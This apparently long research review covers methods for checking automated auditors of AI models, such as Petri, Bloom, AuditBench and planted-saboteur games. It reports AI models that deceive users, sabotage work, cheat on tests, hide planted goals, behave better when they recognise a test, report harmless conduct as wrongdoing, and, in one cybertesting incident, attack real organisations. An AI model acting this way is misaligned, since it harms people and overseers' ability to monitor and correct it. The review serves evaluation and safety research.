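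Huang and colleagues describe no control tasks without the trigger, and no choice of threshold can replace them. They run each task with its reference solution and with an agent that does nothing, but these runs check whether the test works. ProbeLLM comes somewhat closer, because it gives the model that writes its descriptions some questions the target answered correctly. But it picks these questions after the search, from whatever the search produced, and they may differ from the failures in many ways besides the suspected cause.

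### Comparing tasks with and without the condition

A better test would treat the finder's description as a hypothesis and collect new evidence for it:

1. Write down the condition and the error before creating any new tests, and don't change them afterwards.
2. Write new tasks in pairs that differ only in the condition. Both versions might ask for the same total from the same sales data, with one requiring a saved file and the other a reply in the chat.
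3. Check both versions for faults in the same way, and run the target on all of them.
4. Compare how often the error occurs in each version, and give an interval for the difference.
5. Adjust for the number of descriptions tested.

In this example, the error to count is finishing the computation without delivering the result, because that can happen in either version. Equal error rates would point to a general tendency to stop early, while rates of 30% on file tasks and 10% on chat tasks would suggest that having to save a file makes the error more likely. With 60 tasks of each kind, treated as two separate groups, the 95% interval for that 20-point difference would be roughly 6 to 34 percentage points. Pairing can narrow the interval because it removes differences in difficulty between pairs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* recommends comparing two models on the same questions for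 the same reason.

Writing more tasks is usually better than running each one many times. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example with 400 runs in total, where scores vary much more between questions than between repeat runs of the same question. Running 100 questions four times each gives an average score with a standard error 68% smaller than running 10 questions 40 times each.

The adjustment in the last step matters because finders produce so many descriptions. If none of ProbeAgent's 536 descriptions were true and someone tested each at the usual 5% significance level, about 27 would pass by chance. A common remedy, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, ranks the results by p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least that large if the condition had no effect, and sets stricter limits for smaller p-values. With 20 descriptions and a target of at most 10% false findings on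 average, the limits are 0.005 for the smallest p-value, 0.01 for the second, and so on. The procedure accepts all results up to the last one that meets its limit. A comparison of 30% with 10% on 60 tasks each has a p-value of about 0.006. It would fail if the other 19 p-values were all large, but pass if one of them were smaller than 0.006.

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) uses most of this design for a related problem, finding differences between a model and a modified version of it. One language model reads 20 pairs of responses and describes a possible difference. A second then scores responses to new prompts by how well they match that description, without being shown which version wrote them. The researchers use a statistical test with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to check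 whether the proposed difference holds.

Many of the proposals failed. For a model whose developers had edited particular facts in it, an average of 41 out of 135 proposals passed on one set of prompts. For a model retrained to reason at length, a much larger change, 108 out of 135 passed. The proposals that failed may still be true, since the test may have missed small differences. But each was plausible enough for a language model to propose after reading 20 examples, much as a finder's model does when it describes a group of failures.

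Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, apply similar checks directly to errors. Their procedure, JANUS, starts with a fixed list of yes-or-no properties of the test questions. It compares the error rate on questions with and without each property, then shuffles the labels to see how large a difference chance would produce. Properties that stand out are tested again on a second set of questions, where the difference must have the same direction and be at least ten percentage points.

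In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 160 questions that asked it to find a code in a document full of linked tables. It got 65.0% wrong when finding the code took a long chain of lookups, and 7.5% wrong otherwise. The gap was 67 percentage points in the half of the questions used for discovery and 48 in the other half. We should expect a gap to shrink like this when people pick a pattern because it looks large, which is a good reason to measure a weakness on tests that weren't used to find it.

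JANUS confirmed six patterns in this experiment, but five of them involved long chains. Passing a statistical test doesn't make two descriptions distinct, so a finder can still count one weakness several times. The standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure selected the same six patterns. When Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors so that no real pattern remained, the standard procedure with the same second check confirmed at least one false pattern in 1.4% to 1.6% of trials, compared with 2.6% to 8.5% for JANUS. A finder could therefore use the standard correction instead of the more elaborate one.

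Neither method confirmed anything on samples from two public benchmarks. Because the samples were small, this is only weak evidence that the model had no weaknesses there. Repantis and colleagues estimate that with 160 questions, JANUS would detect a 15-point difference less than 9% of the time. The difference would have to be about 36 points for an 80% chance of detection.

A test of one description chosen in advance needs less data. To have an 80% chance of telling a 30% error rate from a 10% one at the usual significance level, a researcher needs about 62 tasks with the condition and 62 without. Correcting for many descriptions would raise these numbers, and pairing the tasks carefully could lower them. For agents this is a lot of testing, since 124 environments is more than a third of the number in the ProbeAgent experiment. A developer could reserve such tests for the few weaknesses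 that would be hard to repair or dangerous to leave alone. Short questions are much cheaper to test. At ProbeLLM's cost of 5 to 10 cents per test, 124 would cost about $6 to $12.

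## Searching for harmful or deceptive conduct, where there is no answer key

An agent that failed to save a report might still tell its user that the file is in the folder. A program can confirm that the file is missing, but it can't determine whether the agent lied, because the agent may have had good reason to think its last command worked. Researchers who search for deception, flattery or sabotage usually have no reference answer, so they need a description of the conduct, a situation where the target could engage in it, and a judge that reads a record of what the target wrote and did, then decides how well it fits the description.

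The test is also no longer a fixed question, because deceiving a user or undermining a project can take many steps. The finder has to keep a conversation going and invent what happens next, so two models that start from the same situation can face quite different tests.

### How Petri runs an audit

In October 2025 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, released Petri, an open-source tool for searches of this kind. An audit has four steps:

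1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, which says in ordinary language what to investigate. One of the original seeds, reproduced by hsiangjenli, in *[note] Introduction to automated AI security auditing framework petri*, is just "Try to find out what secrets the target AI is hiding."
2. A language model called the auditor, which is Petri's generator, plans the audit and sets the scene. It writes the target's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, and defines tools for the target, such as an email account.
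3. The auditor plays the user. When the target calls a tool, the auditor also makes up the result, so the emails and files exist only as text. It can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another approach, or write the opening words of the target's reply.
4. A judge scores the transcript on several dimensions, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users or praising them at the expense of accuracy). Researchers then read the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

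Anthropic first tried Petri on 14 models with 111 seeds. Average scores for misaligned behaviour ranged from about 0.15 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better than GPT-5. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) expanded the library to 181 seeds. Two auditors from different companies ran every seed on each target, and three models judged each transcript, which gave 1,086 scores per target. These scores provide much less evidence than 1,086 independent ones would, because they all come from the same 181 scenarios.

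The averages are useful mainly for comparing models, because they depend on the mix of seeds. Suppose only 10 of the 181 seeds give the target any reason to deceive a user. A model with the maximum deception score on those 10 and zero on the rest would average 0.055. Adding 10 more seeds of the same kind would raise the same model's average to 0.105. Anthropic likewise calls the frequency of such seeds "largely arbitrary".

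In one of the best-known findings from this kind of audit, Anthropic reported in its documentation for Claude 4 that models sometimes try to expose apparent wrongdoing by the organisation they work for, if they have powerful tools, broad access to information and explicit freedom to act. Using Petri, Anthropic later found that models sometimes tried to report a company for harmless conduct, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. This suggests that the models may be following a familiar kind of story more than a consistent concern about harm.

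Anthropic then removed parts of the scenario one at a time. Taking away the target's freedom to act had the largest effect, lowering GPT-5's average score from about 0.25 to below 0.05. Scores also fell when the organisation's leaders were not involved or when there was no wrongdoing. ProbeAgent's sibling tasks lack this kind of comparison, with and without a suspected cause. The results support a narrower description of the weakness, that models told to act on their own initiative often report what looks like wrongdoing.

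### Many scenarios for one behaviour

Petri explores widely and may turn up conduct that nobody was looking for. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, present a companion tool for the next step, when a researcher has one behaviour in mind and wants to test for it many times. In the first of Bloom's four stages, a model reads a description of the behaviour, with example transcripts if there are any, and writes a fuller account of what to measure. In the second, it invents scenarios, each with a user, a system prompt and a setting. In the third, a model acts out the scenarios with the target, playing the user and the tools as Petri's auditor does but without going back to try again. In the last, a judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. The main result is

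elicitation rate = conversations scored 7 or higher ÷ all conversations.

Gupta and colleagues tested 16 models for four behaviours: encouraging a user's delusions, resisting shutdown, favouring themselves when they should be neutral judges, and long-running sabotage. They ran 100 conversations per model for each behaviour and repeated this three times, for 19,200 conversations in all. In the sabotage tests, the system prompt told the model to pursue a hidden harmful goal. A high sabotage rate therefore shows that a model is able and willing to follow such instructions, but does not show whether it would sabotage work unprompted.

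To check the judge, Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand. Claude Opus 4.1's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with theirs, where 1 would mean the same order, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came second at 0.75. With only 40 transcripts, the true figure for Opus could plausibly be from about 0.7 to 0.9. A rank correlation also doesn't show whether the judge's scores are too high or too low overall. A judge that gave every transcript one point too many would put them in nearly the same order, but more of them would reach the threshold of 7. Opus and the human scorers agreed best on the lowest and highest scores, which eases this concern somewhat. Gupta and colleagues had refined the judge's instructions by studying Opus's and Sonnet's mistakes, which probably raised both models' correlations.

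Models with planted behaviours, such as the 56 built by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), can be used to test whether the search finds conduct that is really there, which agreement on a transcript can't show.

The elicitation rate depends on how Bloom is set up. Gupta and colleagues had four models act out the same scenarios, and the results varied substantially with the choice of model. In tests of whether four Claude models favour themselves, Sonnet 4.5 ranked least biased under nearly every setting, but the order of the other three changed with how much reasoning the evaluating model did. Gupta and colleagues therefore ask users to publish the full configuration with any rate.

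### Training a model to search

Petri and Bloom give instructions to general-purpose models. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* describes a different approach, in which researchers train a model specifically to find prompts that lead a target to a chosen behaviour. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* treats this as a problem of working backwards from the behaviour to the prompts that could have produced it. By Bayes' rule,

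P(prompt | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | prompt) × P(prompt).

The first factor on the right is the chance that the target shows the behaviour after a given prompt. The second is how likely the prompt itself is, so a strange string of characters gets little weight even if it triggers the behaviour every time. The researchers first train a "reverse model", which predicts a prompt from a response. They then use reinforcement learning to reward prompts that make the behaviour more likely, and add a step to keep the prompts varied. Without that step, an investigator could easily keep reusing one successful trick, as DeepMind's question-writing model did with the word "invisible".

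A trained investigator can search for a new behaviour without starting from scratch. But its reward depends on whether the target shows the behaviour, so its success rate is like any other failure rate found by searching for failures.

### When the auditor leads the target

An auditor that writes the instructions, the user's messages and the results of every action has a lot of influence over what the target does. If the auditor tries hard enough to produce misconduct, the transcript may be better evidence about the auditor than about the target.

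Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, saw this happen in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), when they used a modified Petri to test whether four models would sabotage AI safety research. Their auditor's instructions included the line "Your ultimate goal as an auditor is to find misalignment" and a requirement that the target be convinced that the task was against its interests. The auditor sometimes turned the harmless task of improving a model's mathematics into training a model to solve pupils' homework for them instead of teaching them, and some targets refused.

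When Souly and colleagues removed the pressure from the instructions, refusals fell for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but rose slightly for an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. The pressure did not produce sabotage. The judge flagged a small number of conversations, but people who reviewed a sample of them found only false alarms, mostly cases where the target had a reasonable justification for doing the task in a less than ideal way. This null result is more persuasive because the auditor was trying to provoke sabotage.

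Gupta and colleagues found that more forceful, persuasive or manipulative evaluators were no better at bringing out Claude Sonnet 4's tendency to favour itself. Longer conversations tended to reduce it, because the model had a chance to reconsider its first answer. This is one fairly mild behaviour in one model, and the result could be different for conduct that takes more persuasion to bring out.

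An auditor that goes back to an earlier point in a conversation and tries more versions of it is more likely to see the conduct at least once, as with ProbeAgent's repeated runs. Souly and colleagues therefore report whether the conduct occurred in the last version, whether it occurred in any version, and the share of versions in which it occurred. Only the share does not favor an auditor simply for trying more versions.

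A researcher can also deal with leading by making the pressure part of the claim. If a model deceived a user only after ten messages begging for reassurance, "the model deceives users" is misleading, but "the model deceives users who repeatedly beg for reassurance" may be both true and important. Rerunning the scenario without the begging, as Anthropic did with the parts of its whistleblowing scenario, would show whether the begging was needed.

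### When the scenario is unrealistic

Souly and colleagues found that Petri's auditor, left to itself, may invent suspiciously convenient tools, produce obviously fake results, or play an unrealistic user. A target's behavior in such a setting is poor evidence of how it would behave in deployment.

They responded by copying Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They studied the requests it sends to its model and gave the auditor a fixed set of tools and a detailed system prompt based on those requests. They then simulated the same kinds of task that appeared in records of AISI staff using Claude Code, and asked models to pick which of two transcripts came from a test. Most models did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. But the models could still tell the sabotage scenarios from real use, often citing how sensitive and high-stakes the scenarios were.

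Souly and colleagues distinguish clues in the environment, such as a fake-looking file, from clues in the task itself. Better simulation can remove clues in the environment, but those in the task may be unavoidable, because a test of whether a model would sabotage safety research has to involve safety research. They argue that this matters less if the model will face the same tasks in real use, since it would be just as suspicious there.

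Petri 2.0 added two measures against clues in the environment. A classifier checks each of the auditor's messages before the target sees it and sends implausible ones back to be rewritten. Anthropic also rewrote the seeds by hand, because the auditor had filled in the details of vague seeds badly. The new versions supply names, places and background, and make opportunities for misconduct less obvious. Dish, an add-on that Anthropic announced with Petri 3.0, runs the audit with the target's real system prompt and surrounding software. In a separate study of reward hacking, where a model meets the letter of a task but not its intent, Anthropic gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. The table shows what these changes achieved.

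| Change to the audit | Measured effect |
|---|---|
| Tools and system prompt modelled on Claude Code | Sonnet 4.5 judged the result less test-like than the original Petri in 74% of comparisons |
| Rewritten seeds | Claude models voiced awareness of a test 21.7% less often |
| Classifier for implausible messages | 37.2% less often |
| Rewritten seeds and classifier | 47.3% less often |
| Real system prompts, tools and codebases | Audits won 32.8% of comparisons for realism, up from 4.6% |

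The middle three figures are median relative reductions, so a drop of 47.3% could mean a fall from 30% of conversations to about 16%.

A more realistic test of conduct isn't necessarily a better one. For several models, Anthropic's changes also reduced "unprompted initiative", meaning drastic actions that nobody had asked for. Anthropic read the transcripts and found that some targets had missed the opportunity to act, which now came later and among more mundane material, so the drop may not reflect better conduct. In the study of reward hacking, much more realistic audits didn't significantly change how often the targets cheated. Perhaps the artificial settings hadn't affected the targets much, or the study was too small to detect the difference.

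### When the target recognises a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use, so an audit can miss harmful or deceptive conduct. This is the most serious of the three doubts, because the problem gets worse as models become more capable.

Researchers first looked for remarks in which the target says it may be in a test. In Souly and colleagues' scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 made such remarks in 36.3% of cases when it reasoned before acting, and the early Opus 4.5 in 17.1%. But the targets often mentioned a test and later reasoned as if the situation were real, so such a remark doesn't necessarily mean that the target acted on that possibility.

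A model may also recognize a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, cites UK AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed that awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. For its predecessor, the figures were 72% and 11%. Part of the gap may arise because a model can identify a test when asked without having thought about it during the task. Even so, counting remarks about being tested could miss a great deal of awareness, and the reductions Anthropic measured for Petri 2.0 were only in such remarks. Anthropic expects unspoken awareness to have fallen too, but says it has no concrete evidence of how much.

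UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) makes written reasoning look even less dependable. It found that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when told to. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write that many of the properties that let people oversee models are weakening, some faster than they had expected. The report also found that models sometimes behave differently when they are being monitored, according to a Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

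Some evaluators therefore look inside the model. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal states, and a judge scored how far those states showed it treating the situation as a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the audit transcripts scored at least 6 out of 10, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. A score that high means the awareness was connected to a concrete choice the model made. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Outsiders usually can't do this work, so Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models for deception, argues that external evaluators need access to the models' internals.

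*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measures how telling a model that it is being tested changes its behaviour. The experiment gave models a coding task with a tempting way to cheat, and in some runs added one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and it took only a couple of days and covered one obviously artificial task. But it suggests that for at least one current model, believing that it is being tested can greatly change how it behaves.

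The 34% may itself underestimate how often Fable 5.2 would cheat if it suspected nothing. If it had recognised half of the original runs as tests without being told, and cheated in 7% of those, it would have had to cheat in 61% of the others to reach 34% overall. Nobody knows what share of the runs it actually recognised, so the estimate can't be corrected, but the correction could be large. Consistent with this, Fable 5.2 cheated on a control task, an ordinary benchmark problem that had exploitable flaws but hadn't been built as a trap.

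Thinking that nothing is real can also lead a model to do something harmful. In July 2026, UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and with Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards turned off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model frequently gave invalid reasons for thinking that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

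A developer can't dismiss misconduct in an audit just because the target wrote that it was in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such conduct as important evidence of a fault in the model. Good conduct deserves more suspicion, because, as Souly and colleagues acknowledge, a model might sabotage research only when it was confident of not being caught. Their audit would not have detected that.

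### From a transcript to a rate

If a careful reader agrees with the judge that a target deceived its user, the transcript shows that the model can do so given the recorded instructions, tools and course of conversation. It doesn't show how often the model deceives people in use. Gupta and colleagues describe Bloom as measuring how often a behaviour occurs, but the rate applies to the scenarios Bloom generated, and they acknowledge that the true prevalence is generally unknown. A sample of real conversations, like the one OpenAI used in *Deployment Simulation*, is better for estimating how often the conduct occurs in use, provided it is common enough to appear in the sample.

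A search can sometimes establish a minimum rate for rare conduct. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, trains agents to write realistic prompts that bring out a specified behaviour in models such as Llama and Qwen. Its summary in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* describes a "propensity bound", a lower limit on how often and how strongly a model's responses show the behaviour. To illustrate the general idea with invented numbers, suppose that one in 10,000 user prompts is of a certain kind, and that a model encourages a delusion in 40% of its replies to such prompts. The model then encourages a delusion in at least 0.004% of all its replies, even if it never does so in response to other prompts. The calculation depends on knowing how common such prompts are. If they are actually ten times rarer, the minimum falls to 0.0004%.

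## Tests in which the weakness was planted beforehand

Checking the tests, the marking and whether a failure recurs protects against a finder reporting weaknesses that the target doesn't have. These checks can't show which weaknesses the finder missed, because nobody has a complete list of an ordinary model's weaknesses. A finder that reports twelve real weaknesses may have found all of them, or only twelve out of two hundred.

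Researchers can count misses by planting a weakness in a model and then testing a finder that has no information about it. Counting false reports is harder because the model has other weaknesses too, so a report that doesn't match the planted one may still be true. The researchers have to test each report on the model, or run the finder on a clean control, a similar model with nothing planted in it.

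An experiment in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) shows why the control matters. The researchers trained five pairs of language models and planted a hidden bad behaviour in one model of each pair, such as leaving out safety warnings when its instructions implied that nobody would review the reply. They then tried ten prompting tricks meant to reveal such behaviours. The tricks brought out the bad behaviour at indistinguishable rates in the planted and clean models. Anyone who had tested only the planted models could have mistaken those results for successful detection.

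### A blind audit of 32 medical models

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) counted both misses and false reports. Their targets are statistical models rather than language models. Each uses 25 facts about a stroke patient, such as age and blood pressure, to predict one of two outcomes: death within six months, or death or dependency at six months. Liu and Yang trained four types of model for each outcome, which gave eight clean models. They then made three flawed copies of each, with one flaw per copy.

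The flaws change the log-odds of a prediction. On this scale 0 means a risk of 50%, and a drop of 1 from there means a risk of 27%. There were eight flaws of each kind:

- An under-predicted subgroup has its log-odds lowered by 1. In one model this affected women who had lost part of their field of vision.
- A reversed risk factor has the opposite of its normal effect. In one model, older patients appeared less likely to die.
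- An implausible step raises or lowers the log-odds by 1 above an arbitrary cut-off, such as an age of 69.

The finder was a single agent, GPT-6 Astra. It had a tool that ran its code and returned the target's predictions for any patients it made up. It audited each of the 32 models three times, in separate sessions. Its instructions named the three kinds of problem but didn't mention planted flaws, and a clean model and its flawed copies got the same instructions. GPT-6 Astra had to describe each problem it found in a form that a program could check.

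Liu and Yang fixed their plan and judging rules before training any model, and locked the list of flaws before the first audit. This kept them from adjusting the definition of success to fit the results. They amended seven points, all before the first audit. One amendment closed a leak in which the tool's error messages exposed the software layer that added the flaws. They kept the plan in a private repository instead of a public registry, so outsiders have to rely partly on their account.

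GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits, or 96%, and listed it first in 68 of them. The evidence is thinner than 72 audits would suggest, because the three audits of a model always agreed. Liu and Yang adjust for this with the formula

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of audits, m is the number per model and ρ is the correlation between audits of the same model. With ρ equal to 1, this gives 72/3, or 24. The 95% interval for the success rate is therefore 80% to 99%, when 72 independent audits would have given about 88% to 99%. The agreement also means that combining the three audits of each model would not have found any more flaws.

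All three misses came from one model, in which Liu and Yang had reversed the effect of a disorder of spatial vision. This was the smallest reversal they planted. The original effect averaged 0.29 on the log-odds scale, compared with 0.44 to 1.75 for the reversals that GPT-6 Astra found. One missed reversal can't establish a detection limit, but it suggests that the 96% applies to large flaws.

### How many of the reports were false

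The 96 audits produced 1,132 reported problems, of which a program could check 1,089. Liu and Yang expected at most 10% to fail the check they had specified in advance, but 60% failed. To pass, a step or subgroup needed an average effect of at least 0.25 in the reported direction, and a reversed risk factor had to lower the predicted risk on average.

Liu and Yang then sorted the failed reports, using categories that they chose after seeing the results:

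| Kind of report | Checkable | Passed | Real but smaller | True for some patients | Not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 921 | 378 | 409 | 50 | 84 |
| Reversed direction | 113 | 22 | 0 | 29 | 62 |
| Subgroup | 55 | 34 | 3 | 0 | 18 |
| All | 1,089 | 434 | 412 | 79 | 164 |

Most of the failed reports therefore described something present in the model. But the "real but smaller" category has no lower limit, and the median step in it was 0.15, which would move a risk of 50% to about 54%. Almost all of these steps came from two types of model whose predictions rise and fall in small steps by design, so a doctor would gain little from a list of them.

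For 15% of the checkable reports, Liu and Yang couldn't find the described behaviour in the model at all. The share was 9% for reports of steps and 55% for reports of reversed directions. GPT-6 Astra found a planted reversal in 21 audits, so at least 21 of the 22 direction reports that passed were of planted reversals. At most one of the other 92 direction reports passed. So when GPT-6 Astra reported that a risk factor worked backwards and nobody had reversed it, the report was nearly always wrong about the model's average behaviour.

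GPT-6 Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 audits of clean models. It listed an average of 17.3 problems for clean models and 10.0 for flawed ones, so a user who doesn't know whether a model is flawed can't tell from the length of the list. The first problem on the list passed the check in six of the 24 audits. In 11 audits, Liu and Yang couldn't find that problem in the model.

If ten models in a hundred had a serious flaw like the planted ones, then at the rates in this study GPT-6 Astra would put the flaw at the top of its list for about nine of those ten. It would also list a top problem for about 79 of the other 90, so only about one top-listed problem in nine would be a serious flaw. Checking each top-listed problem by program would leave about 22 from the clean models, raising the share to about three in ten. The check needs only more predictions from the target. Liu and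 Yang recommend that a program run it on every report before a person reads the list.

The researchers also wrote an ordinary program to search for the same three kinds of flaw. It found all 24, and none of its 45 reports failed the check. It was almost guaranteed to pass, because it reported only what the check's own measures had picked up. It also had a list of established risk factors, whereas GPT-6 Astra had to rely on its own knowledge of them. Even so, the comparison suggests that someone who knows which kinds of flaw to expect may not need a language model to find them. The main reason to use one is to find unexpected kinds of flaw. The study can't measure how well a model does that, because its instructions named all three kinds.

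Liu and Yang also asked GPT-6 Astra to find relationships in the models that doctors wouldn't expect. It found 601 in the clean models, and 11% of them held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of facts. A standard statistical scan found fewer relationships, but 28% of them held. After Liu and Yang removed relationships that didn't hold in the original data, the rates were similar, at 33% and 30%. So GPT-6 Astra could accurately describe a pattern in a model even when the pattern was only noise that the model had learned.

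### Auditing games with language models

Researchers usually plant a weakness in a language model by training it to behave badly. In an auditing game, one team trains the model and another investigates it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues used a model that had learned to hide a goal related to reward hacking, and three of four human teams discovered the goal. Four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate, and each team can play a given game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer.

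Agents can start each attempt without that knowledge. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes three agents for different parts of an audit. The first, an investigator, could talk to the target, search its training data and use tools that read its internal activity. It found the same hidden goal in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions, and it tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. When Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

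Combining runs helped, but less than it could have. If the runs were independent, at least one in four would succeed 43% of the time, and at least one in ten would succeed 75% of the time. The actual success rate with many runs was 42%, which suggests that either the investigators tended to fail together or the combining agent didn't always recognise the right answer. Anthropic also used this game to develop the investigator, so the rate on an unfamiliar model could be lower.

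The second agent writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher names. In 88% of runs, its tests distinguished models with the planted behaviour from models without it. Most of its failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours. The third agent explores without being told what to look for, and found seven of ten planted behaviours. With only ten behaviours, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 89%. The agent also produced many transcripts that looked worrying and that a person had to review, and its score doesn't account for the false alarms among them.

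### AuditBench's 56 models

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a much larger set of targets by planting 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta. Some of the behaviours, such as flattering the user, show up in most conversations. Others, such as giving only positive feedback to people from Anthropic or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, need a particular setting.

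Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways, by training the model either on example conversations or on invented documents that describe the model behaving that way. They then trained each version not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which produced 56 models. This second stage was needed because models trained on documents had confessed on about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on conversations on about 9%. After the stronger training, these rates fell to about 2% and 1%.

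The investigator ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It audited each target 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools and ended each audit with ten guesses. With ordinary conversation alone, it named the planted behaviour in 35.5% of audits. The most useful added tool had a second model write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text outside the usual chat format. This raised the rate to 58.0%. When the investigator had to write such openings itself, it did no better than without the tool, partly because in two-thirds of the audits it didn't use the tool at all.

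An extra tool can also make an agent worse at finding weaknesses. One tool altered the target's internal activity to make it more honest, but this often led targets to admit to misconduct they hadn't engaged in. The agent spent its time on these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

Sheshadri and colleagues don't count false reports. An audit succeeds if any of the ten guesses is right, however many of the others are wrong. Because there are only 14 behaviours, a finder that memorised ten of them and submitted the same list every time would succeed on 40 of the 56 models, or 71%, without examining any of them. The investigator didn't do this, but the calculation shows that a success rate means little when wrong guesses aren't penalised. Scoring the wrong guesses would not be simple, though, because some may describe real faults that Llama had before the training.

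Detection rates also varied widely around the average, depending on the behaviour. With conversation alone, the agent found a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but found a habit of agreeing with users' mistakes in only 17. When it also had summaries of conversations that Petri had held with the target, it found the concern for animal welfare in 37 audits and the habit of agreeing in 41. Repeating the same kind of audit would help little with a behaviour that it almost never finds. Adding a second finder that works differently may help more, although Sheshadri and colleagues did not test such a combination.

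### Telling a saboteur from a clean model

When a developer is deciding whether to release a model, wrongly flagging a safe model matters as much as missing an unsafe one. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested this decision with five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had trained three to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and left two as clean controls. Anthropic's internal version of Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a researcher who didn't know which models were saboteurs had two hours to judge the results.

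The researcher classified all five models correctly, which would happen about 3% of the time by guessing. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each clean model. The automated audit alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It described the sabotage correctly in almost all of the individual transcripts, but this evidence disappeared when the software averaged the scores and summarised thousands of transcripts in one report. The clean models also misbehaved in various ways, which raised their averages and made the saboteurs stand out less. The researcher caught the other two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

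This result is encouraging for the easiest version of the problem, because Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game, in which a human team missed one of the two models with a planted weakness and wrongly accused all three clean ones. The clean models had been given odd but harmless habits to mislead the team.

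### Whether success carries over to natural weaknesses

A system that finds planted weaknesses may still miss natural ones, because its success depends on how researchers planted the weaknesses. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing. It was 22.2% for models with the same 14 behaviours that were trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confessing. Nobody knows which group is closer to a model that developed a weakness by accident.

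In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and Fornasiere (2026) found similar differences for tools that read a model's internal activity. They built 61 small models with seven training techniques. How easily the tools could identify a planted behaviour depended strongly on the technique, even when the models showed the behaviour equally often. More realistic training, in which the examples were part of the model's normal development, often made the behaviour harder to identify. Success rates from the usual techniques may therefore overstate how well the tools work.

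Training a model to misbehave can also damage its other abilities. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, planted biases in medical reasoning, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients, and had an agent audit 163 of the resulting models three times each. Damage affected the audits, as they expected, but not in a consistent direction. Racially biased models that kept more of their medical accuracy showed more of their bias to a tool that reads internal activity, while gender-biased models that kept more of their general conversational ability showed less. So no simple correction would turn a success rate on damaged models into one for ordinary models.

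Sometimes a model barely shows the behaviour planted in it. Kane and colleagues checked 13 AuditBench behaviours in versions built on a smaller Qwen model. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen did. Only seven passed. A finder that reports nothing about one of the other six may be right, but automatic scoring would count this as a miss. The problem doesn't affect the main AuditBench results in the same way, because Sheshadri and colleagues found that all 56 Llama versions showed their behaviour more strongly than the original model did.

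The most direct evidence would come from trying one method on both planted and natural weaknesses, which Kane and colleagues did with a method based on training. They train the target briefly on examples of a suspected behaviour, but update only a small random share of the parameters that such training would normally change. A model that already has the behaviour should pick it up more easily than one that doesn't. Their measure is

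recovered share = behaviour score after limited training ÷ score after full training.

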